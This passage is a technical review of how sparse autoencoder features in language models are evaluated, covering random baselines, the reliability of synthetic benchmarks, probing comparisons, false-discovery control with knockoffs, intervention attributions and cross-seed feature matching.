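They expected the control to score at chance, because it gives no word a consistent vector. A language model described and scored 100 latents from each SAE, mostly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as model size increased. Explained variance did not clearly separate trained from random networks either.

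One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the examples on which it was most active, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks, it tended to be lower, and latents did not become more complex in later layers.

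Entropy alone does not measure quality, since the control had consistently high entropy, but it is more informative when combined with autointerp. In the largest model, only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description fitted.

Most latents in the random networks detected single tokens. One at layer 20 of a re-randomised network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The language model wrongly described this simple, regular pattern as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

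Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the similar scores. The first is that the structure comes from the input. Suppose an input vector $x$ is already a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is sparse. A layer with a random weight matrix $W$ then produces

$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\cdot\text{noise}$$

which has the same sparse $z$ with new directions. An SAE can find these directions although the layer has learned nothing. Non-linear layers do not preserve the structure exactly, but in a small example with three sparse features it survived a random two-layer network.

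The other explanation is that random networks add sparsity of their own. The researchers passed sparse toy data and structureless Gaussian data through a random two-layer network. The sparse data was much easier for SAEs to encode beforehand, but afterwards SAEs could encode the two almost equally sparsely. Word vectors also became easier to encode after passing through such a network. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. The control's failure shows that high autointerp scores need tokens with consistent vectors. Single-token latents are also what one would expect if the structure comes mainly from the input.

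Larger models also had larger SAEs, because each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had coordinates. The largest model's SAE had 262,144 latents, several times the size of the model's vocabulary and enough for one to detect each token. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs grow, which would explain why scores rose with model size. However, the results for Pythia-160M were stable across an eightfold range of SAE widths, so width may not be the main reason.

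### Random directions inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network as trained and randomised the SAE instead. Their three baselines each restrict either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights:

- *Frozen Decoder.* The directions are random vectors that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder.* The directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting vector. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
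- *Frozen Encoder.* The encoder's weights are random and never change, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each SAE had 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance and autointerp, they used two other tests. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, from other examples, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new ones. Causal editing replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the target attribute and how well it leaves the others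 unchanged.

The headline comparison is 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the full SAE on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, while the other two come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. These are the results for one SAE design at an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
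|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Each SAE took about 12 hours to train, so the researchers ran three seeds per variant and used t-tests. A Monte Carlo p-value would have needed dozens of null draws. Across two models and three layers, the full SAE was significantly better than the baseline in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that the baseline "matches" the full SAE therefore overstates most of these results, although the gaps are often small.

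The editing scores also have a high floor, because an edit that changes nothing fails completely on the target attribute and succeeds completely on the others, for an average of 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline failed to train, explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The full SAE scored 0.527, which leaves almost no room for a comparison at that layer to show a difference.

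### What the random baselines still learn

The baselines are less random than their names suggest. The Frozen Decoder still learns an encoder with about 170 million weights. For the results in the table, the researchers also drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell to 0.43.

Even 0.43 sounds like a substantial achievement for random directions, but selection alone accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose a program rebuilds a vector as a multiple of the sum of the $k$ dictionary directions closest to it. If those directions have an average cosine of $c$ with the vector and are otherwise unrelated, the share of variance explained is

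$$\frac{kc^2}{1+(k-1)c^2}$$

The closest 160 of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.0655 with any given vector, which gives an explained variance of 41% even if the activations are pure noise. Explained variance at this width and L0 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.41, not zero.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than its limit of 0.8 suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting vector lying within that limit of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, so the decoder's directions cannot point exactly at the feature. But they can reach a cosine of about 0.6 to it, because a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to one of two perpendicular vectors can have a cosine of 0.6 to the other. By comparison, two random directions in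 this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore contain rough approximations of thousands of learned features.

Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the largest possible cosine with a feature from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so directions far from any feature can still score nearly as well. But 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical cosine for a random direction, and the encoder can still learn.

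Freezing the decoder also tests autointerp and sparse probing indirectly, because neither uses the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrates this by comparing a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with a copy whose decoder directions he shuffled among the latents, and with a random-weight SAE whose threshold he set to give the same L0.

| SAE | Autointerp | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
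|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Every latent in the shuffled copy has the wrong direction, so the copy is useless as a description of the activations, but only the editing score reflects this. The random SAE scores well above chance on autointerp and probing even though only its threshold is trained, but it scores clearly below the original. For these two scores, a Frozen Encoder is a stronger test than a Frozen Decoder. It also did worse than the full SAE, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on autointerp, while the full SAE averaged 0.90.

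### Artificial activations with known features

Artificial data lets researchers compare a dictionary directly with the features that generated the activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the settings matched the true values.

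When all features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. The formula for random directions shows that a dictionary unrelated to the true features could explain about 63% in this setting, so 67% was not evidence of success. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, and the researchers suspect that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three designs failed in training.

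In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

Explained variance can be high in this case because it weights features by how often they occur, while the recovery rate counts each feature once. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore fail to recover most of the features with little loss of explained variance. For a claim about a particular latent, its frequency matters more than the average recovery rate.

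Chanin tested the benchmarks themselves using artificial data from SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known features. Some are arranged in trees, where a feature can occur only if its parent does. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven levels of L0. He also included three degraded controls and an oracle whose latents are the 4,096 most common features with their exact values.

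He then ranked the SAEs by benchmark score and by how closely their directions matched the true ones, and correlated the two rankings for the 35 trained SAEs. Three benchmarks could be adapted to artificial data. Besides sparse probing, they were:

- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)*, which removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class and checks whether probes for related classes are spared.
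- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)*, which trains a probe on data where two attributes always coincide, removes the latents tied to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true quality, few latents | Correlation, many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 or 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1 or 16 latents) | +0.48 | +0.87 |
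| TPP (10 or 500 latents removed) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents removed) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the truth reasonably well. As a negative control, Chanin probed for single features too rare to be in the dictionaries, and the correlation was low, as expected, at 0.01 to 0.23. TPP showed the opposite pattern at its usual setting of 10 latents, with a correlation of 0.42 for features outside the dictionary and none for those inside. SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at its usual setting. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores also fell during training when many latents were removed. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

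Sparse probing can identify a poor SAE, but it has trouble ranking good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The table omits autointerp and causal editing because the artificial data have no text to describe and no language model to edit, so their agreement with the true features remains untested.

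### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should make it easier to detect a concept from few or flawed examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with labels ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs trained on it. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

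They tested whether adding SAE probes improves a toolkit of five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes in the toolkit and once without. Choosing by validation score avoids giving SAEs the benefit of a search on the test set.

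With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe won the selection on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little there, since an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so they turned to four harder settings:

| Setting | What they varied | Outcome for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain for the toolkit |
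| Unequal classes | From 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average gain for the toolkit |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with a new language, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels or from the old distribution cannot guide the choice of method.

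A latent's name can be misleading, as one failure on shifted data shows. A latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't fire on the phrase at all. Its association with the English phrase is strong and generalises to new English sentences, so "living room in English text" would be a better name.

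Some apparent advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. In another test, a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences revealed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but the researchers later found that an ordinary logistic regression revealed them too.

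### Weak metrics or weak dictionaries

When a trained SAE barely outscores a random baseline, either the score is too crude to detect what the SAE learned or the SAE learned little. The experiments on real networks mainly support the first explanation. If a score stays the same when the decoder is shuffled, or is as high for a "Stark" detector in a random network as for a latent in a trained one, it cannot show whether a dictionary is good. Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues both present their findings as criticism of the metrics, not as a judgment of SAEs.

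Benchmark scores are also noisy. Chanin reran benchmarks on an unchanged SAE and estimated that two single-run scores for probing with one latent must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The headline probing gap was about 0.03. It came from averages of three runs, which are more precise than single runs, but an insignificant difference with three runs is still weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

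Some results also suggest that SAEs learned something beyond the baselines. The full SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 41% for selection among random directions. Five of its latents together classified concepts with 85% accuracy, compared with 80% for the best baseline. In the Pythia experiments, the trained networks, unlike the random ones, had latents that responded consistently to many different tokens.

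The evidence that SAEs miss much of the real structure comes from the artificial data and the probing tasks, and both have limits. Logistic regression on raw activations can use all the information available to an SAE probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the true features might improve on it only mildly. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using current SAEs for probing, but weaker evidence that the latents are not real.

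Both artificial datasets build activations as sums of fixed, randomly chosen directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, so neither represents features that spread over several interacting dimensions. Failure on this data is informative because the SAE's assumptions hold there, but success may not carry over to real activations. TopK, for example, recovered nearly every feature in the simplest artificial data, but on real activations the frozen baselines remained competitive with it, as they did with the other designs.

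Korznikov and colleagues also treat their features as independent, and argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. That may be true, but other properties of their data may make recovery harder than it is in a real model. Their data has about one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas an L0 of 160 in Gemma-2-2B means one for every 14. If the true number of active features is near that L0, real features overlap less, and the 7–9% recovery rate could be too low.

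SynthSAEBench is closer to real activations, because its features are hierarchical and correlated and outnumber the latents four to one. The three weak designs again did poorly when Korznikov and colleagues trained them on it with their own settings, reaching an average best cosine between 0.31 and 0.50. Chanin used the benchmark's recommended settings and reports 0.56 to 0.79. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because Chanin matched each latent to a different feature, but the difference suggests that training settings explain part of the failure.

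The benchmarks can also behave differently when the data change. Chanin repeated his tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. Among the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, though these values are imprecise because each variant had only five trained SAEs. Sparse probing remained positively correlated with true quality when he included the controls and the oracle. But in two variants it also tracked quality on features the dictionaries were too small to contain, with correlations of about 0.7. Whether sparse probing passes the negative control therefore depends on how often features occur, which nobody knows for a real language model.

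## Testing thousands of sparse features at once

A benchmark score describes a whole dictionary, but researchers usually want to know which of its latents relate to a particular concept. Suppose a researcher tests each of an SAE's 32,768 latents against a label at the 5% level. Even if none of them has anything to do with the label, about 1,638 (32,768 × 0.05) will pass. The extended BIC raises its penalty to account for this kind of search, and significance tests have their own corrections.

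### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32,768 ≈ 0.0000015 here. The chance of at least one false finding cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 5% however the latents depend on each other.

For a latent to pass such a small cut-off, the labels must be shuffled at least 655,359 times, because $B$ shuffles cannot give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. This is feasible for correlations, since each shuffle can be used for all latents and the calculation is a matrix multiplication, but impractical if every shuffle requires refitting a model.

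Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict goal in 1995, which is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. The procedure for $m$ tests and a target rate $q$ is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $kq/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is no higher than this cut-off, and report the first $k$ findings.

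Here is an example with ten latents and $q=0.05$:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.340 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.560 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | No |

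Six of the ten latents pass without a correction. Bonferroni keeps the two with p-values below 0.005, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. The third latent misses its own cut-off but is kept because the fourth, with a p-value of 0.018, meets its cut-off. If all ten latents were null, we would expect 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 of them to have p-values of 0.018 or less, which is 4.5% of the four findings. Keeping all six would raise this estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which exceeds the 5% target.

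Benjamini–Hochberg improves most on Bonferroni when many latents are related to the label. If 500 of the 32,768 latents pass, the cut-off is 500 × 0.05/32,768 ≈ 0.00076, and a permutation test needs about 1,310 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. With 1,500 independent sentences, a latent then needs a correlation of about 0.087 with the label to pass, compared with 0.124 under Bonferroni.

The standard proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Latents that substitute for each other in representing the same content may violate this assumption. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows any dependence but divides $q$ by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is about 11 for this dictionary. No correction fixes p-values that were computed incorrectly, such as by treating tokens from the same document as independent.

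### Why the strongest effects shrink

Even after correction for multiple testing, the top latents on a list still look stronger than they are. Suppose 100 latents each have a true correlation of 0.10 with a label, and a researcher measures them on 1,500 sentences. The measured correlations vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.026. If these errors are independent, the largest of the 100 will average about 0.164. On new sentences, the same latent will average 0.10, because its high first measurement was partly luck.

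Sample splitting also avoids this bias if the researcher selects features on one part of the data and estimates their effects only on the other. It also reduces the number of tests. If the researcher selects 50 features on the first part, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.001 on the second, which takes only 999 shuffles. But a different random split may produce a different list of features.

### Association given the other latents

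The tests so far examine each latent by itself, so they measure marginal association, which can be indirect. If a latent for "terrible" predicts negative reviews, another latent that often fires in the same sentences will also predict them, even if it adds no information of its own.

A stricter test is whether a latent adds any information about the label once we know the values of all the other latents. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, call a feature null if it is independent of the label given all the other features. They note that if two features are identical, the smallest set of features that explains the label may not be unique. Both identical features are then null, because each already provides the other's information.

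Near-duplicates hide each other in almost the same way. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.30 with the label. The correlation between the first latent and the label, after removing what the second explains, is

$$\frac{0.30-0.30\times0.98}{\sqrt{(1-0.30^2)(1-0.98^2)}}\approx0.032$$

With 1,500 sentences, even a single uncorrected test needs 0.051, so both latents would fail, although either one alone is strongly related to the label. Wide dictionaries often contain such pairs, and researchers can handle them by testing similar latents as a group.

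### How Model-X knockoffs work

Model-X knockoffs control the FDR for this conditional association. The researcher creates a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, of each latent and checks whether the latent predicts the label better than its knockoff does.

A copy must carry no information about the label beyond what the original latents carry. Generating it without looking at the labels guarantees this. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must also leave the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged. Shuffling a latent's values across sentences would not meet this second condition, because it breaks the latent's correlations with the others. For a fair comparison, a null latent that often fires alongside the "terrible" latent needs a copy that does so equally often.

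If the latents follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, one can generate suitable copies with

$$\tilde X=X(I-\Sigma^{-1}S)+\text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with covariance $2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S$ and $S$ is a diagonal matrix. Each copy then has the same variance as its original and the same covariances with the other latents. Its covariance with its own original is lower by the corresponding entry of $S$. Larger entries make the copies easier to distinguish from the originals and so give the test more power.

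The researcher then fits one model to the originals and copies together, usually a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The statistic for latent $j$ is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the coefficients of the original and its copy. For a null latent, the two are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A latent with real additional information tends to have a large positive value.

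This symmetry provides an estimate of the false findings. About as many null latents should have $W\ge t$ as have $W\le-t$, and we can count the latter. The procedure known as knockoff+ reports every latent with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\le q$$

For example, if 40 latents have $W\ge0.3$ and three have $W\le-0.3$, the estimated share is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a search with $q=0.1$ reports either at least ten latents or none.

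### The Pythia-70M study

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The labels were the positive or negative sentiment of 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Estimating a covariance matrix for all the latents would have required far more sentences, so the study kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With $q=0.1$, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The threshold rule implies that at most 11 latents had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

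FDR control limits the average share of false findings over many repetitions of the study, so it does not support the paper's suggestion that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". A procedure that reported an entirely false list one time in ten and a perfect list otherwise would also have an FDR of 10%. This list might contain five false findings or thirty. The copies are random and the study used only one seed, so another set of copies could produce a different list.

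Another claim is that 75% of the examined latents "represent noise or spurious correlations". This treats a failure to select a latent as evidence that it is null. The $W$ values suggest that the null share is lower. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive $W$ and 180 did not. On average, at least half of the null latents should be among those 180, so there are probably no more than about 360 null latents, or 70%. That leaves at least about 150 latents with real additional information, more than the 129 selected. This estimate is rough and assumes the copies are good.

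A null latent may still represent something real. It may have a near-duplicate, or it may represent dates or place names, which have little to do with sentiment. A selected latent may be associated with sentiment only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 latents that the study left out, since the test accounts for only the other 511 that it included. Selection also doesn't show that training created the association.

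Null latents should produce negative values of $W$ about as often as positive ones, and the method uses the negative ones to set its threshold. A near-duplicate latent that carries real information can also get a negative $W$ if the lasso happens to give the weight to its copy. The paper also describes latents with strongly negative values, the lowest being −0.445, as "actively misleading" for the task. If a copy consistently appears more useful than its original across many random draws, flawed copies are a likelier explanation than a misleading latent.

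As further support, the paper reports that the average $W$ of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rest, compared with what it calls the usual standard of 2 to 3. Part of this gap comes from selecting the latents by $W$. Even if $W$ were pure Gaussian noise, the top 25% would have a ratio of about 2. The reported classification accuracy of 77.4% is also weak support because it was measured on the training sentences.

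### Gaussian copies of latents that are mostly zero

Model-X knockoffs make no assumption about how the label depends on the latents, but they require the distribution of the latents to be known. The paper overstates this at one point when it claims that its guarantee holds "regardless of the underlying distribution". The third-ranked latent in the study was active on only 5.2% of inputs. Its Gaussian copy is easy to distinguish from the original because the copy contains added noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and can be negative.

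Barber and colleagues worked out how much such a mismatch can matter. For each null feature, they define a quantity $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ that measures how strongly the data reveal which column is the original and which is the copy. It is zero if the assumed distribution is correct. For any $\varepsilon\ge0$,

$$\text{FDR}\le q\,e^{\varepsilon}+P\left(\max_j\widehat{\text{KL}}_j>\varepsilon\right)$$

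If $q=0.1$ and there is a 95% probability that every $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ stays below 0.2, the FDR is at most 0.122 + 0.05 = 0.172. The theorem assumes that the real and assumed distributions allow the same values, which is false for latents that are usually zero. Applying it directly to these latents would make $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ infinite and the bound useless.

The study's FDR may still have been 10% or lower, because the bound covers every possible statistic $W$, including one designed to detect copies. A lasso coefficient uses much less of the data, so it may hardly be affected. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) reports such a case, in which Gaussian copies of categorical HIV mutation data kept the FDR near its target of 0.2 in almost every analysis.

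The 2018 paper *Deep Knockoffs* tested sparse Gaussian variables that are only weakly correlated but strongly dependent. Copies that matched only their means and covariances failed to control the FDR, but copies generated by a trained neural network did control it. SAE latents may well have similar dependence, for instance if one latent fires only when another is silent. A researcher could check the Gaussian copies by generating artificial labels from a few chosen latents and counting how many false findings the procedure reports.

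Estimating the covariance matrix is a further difficulty. For Gaussian features, the theory of Barber and colleagues gives a sufficient condition, which is that the number of examples used for this estimate be much larger than

$$n\,s\,(\ln p)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $p$ the number of features and $s$ the largest number of non-zero entries in a column of the inverse covariance matrix. With 4,096 sentences and 512 latents, this is already about 159,000 for $s=1$. The study estimated the covariance from the same 4,096 sentences. More text would be easy to obtain, because this step needs no labels. *ARK* (2023) develops a theory for distributions learned from the same data, using a different measure of closeness, but its guarantees hold only as the sample grows and some depend on specific models. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) proves for a related split-data method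 that the loss of FDR control vanishes as the estimated distribution becomes accurate.

Near-duplicates also weaken the test for every other latent. The study used the same value for all diagonal entries of $S$, and this value cannot exceed twice the smallest variance in any direction. If the latents are standardised, one pair with a correlation of 0.98 limits the value to 0.04, so every latent has a correlation of at least 0.96 with its own copy. This makes originals and copies hard to separate with the lasso throughout the set.

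### What discovery scores identify

Even a perfectly controlled list of latents would establish only associations, but researchers often use selected latents to change a model's behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether the scores used to select latents predict the effects of such interventions. They considered steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation, and ablation, which sets the latent to zero.

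They define an intervention's attribution as its first-order effect on the output:

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change made to it, and $F(H)$ is the standardised log-probability of the correct answer. Computing the gradient $\nabla F$ takes one backward pass per prompt.

They prove that activations and outputs on natural prompts generally do not determine $\alpha$. We can learn from the prompts how the output varies along directions in which their activations differ, but an intervention may move the activation in another direction. This limit applies to correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients, and corrections for multiple testing do not remove it. Suppose two coordinates are equal on every natural prompt and the output equals the second. A regression on the first coordinate predicts that raising it by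 1 will raise the output by 1, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect.

Guo and colleagues used one SAE each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 7,063 prompts for selecting latents and another 1,755 for evaluation from eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and addition. Their main selection method scored each feature's importance with FDFI, which accounts for dependence between features, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05 within each task.

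They then compared two predictions for the selected latents: the attribution, and the coefficient from regressing the output on the activation's component along the latent's direction, at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Latent–task pairs | Attribution as a share of the coefficient (median, steering) | Ablations with the right sign, gradient / regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% |
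| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% / 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% / 35% |

In a separate test, they selected the latents with the largest coefficients and steered by a small amount. For all 380 latent–task pairs, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient was. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Simulations showed that sampling noise alone could not explain the gap between coefficients and attributions.

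The regression predicted the effects of ablations poorly, partly because of how it was set up. It used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that fires only earlier in the prompt, and the study counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Averaging over all tokens removed most of these zeros, but the regressions still overstated the effects. This is mainly because a slope fitted across different prompts need not match the model's sensitivity at any one of them, and because a regression on one direction also includes the effects of everything that varies with it.

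The choice of score also affected which latents ranked highest. For 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked whether each score's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering response per unit of change. When they steered by one standard deviation, the FDFI statistic picked the right latent in 4 cases, the regression coefficient in 2 and the attribution in all 28. Random choice would be right in about 3.3. However, the attribution is only a local approximation, and it was right in only 5 cases when they steered by five times a latent's maximum activation.

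The researchers also ablated sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients in all 28 cases. The attribution sets also had larger average effects than the FDFI sets in 23 cases, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero once it allowed for variation between tasks. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their earlier results. It also somewhat favours attribution, which selects latents for their predicted effect on the same output that the test measured. The evidence against using correlations or regression coefficients to choose latents for intervention is therefore stronger than the evidence against using FDFI.

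## Whether the same features return in another training run

Correlations, knockoffs and attributions all take the dictionary as given. If the SAE is retrained from a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, many carefully tested latents may have no counterpart in the new dictionary. Comparing dictionaries across seeds mainly tests the third of the five claims, that the data determine one particular direction.

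### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 512 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 512 in another. The usual procedure is:

1. Train two or more SAEs on the same activations, with the same settings and different seeds.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length 1 and compute its cosine with every direction in the other SAE.
3. Match the latents.
4. Report the share whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7.

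The best-match rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if another latent has the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with B1, and 0.60 and 0.20 with B2. Under the best-match rule, both are matched to B1 and both pass. The one-to-one rule pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that total (1.40) is higher than the alternative (1.10), so only A2 passes. Such conflicts seem to be rare. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 97.8% overlap between the sets of latents that the two rules matched.

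### How similar directions are by chance

Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. The probability that any of them reaches 0.7 is below $10^{-100}$, so chance matches don't seem to be a concern.

But SAEs do not choose directions uniformly. Two SAEs trained on the same activations both favour the directions along which those activations vary, and this brings their latents closer together even if neither has found a real feature. The effective number of dimensions gives a rough idea of how much:

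$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. It equals 768 if all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 if a single component dominates.

| Random directions | Dimensions they spread over | Typical best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.14 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 0.38 |
| 16,384 | 25 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.83 |

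The last row applies to dictionaries in which one group of latents is concentrated in a small subspace. Nearly all of a thousand meaningless directions in ten dimensions would have a match above 0.7.

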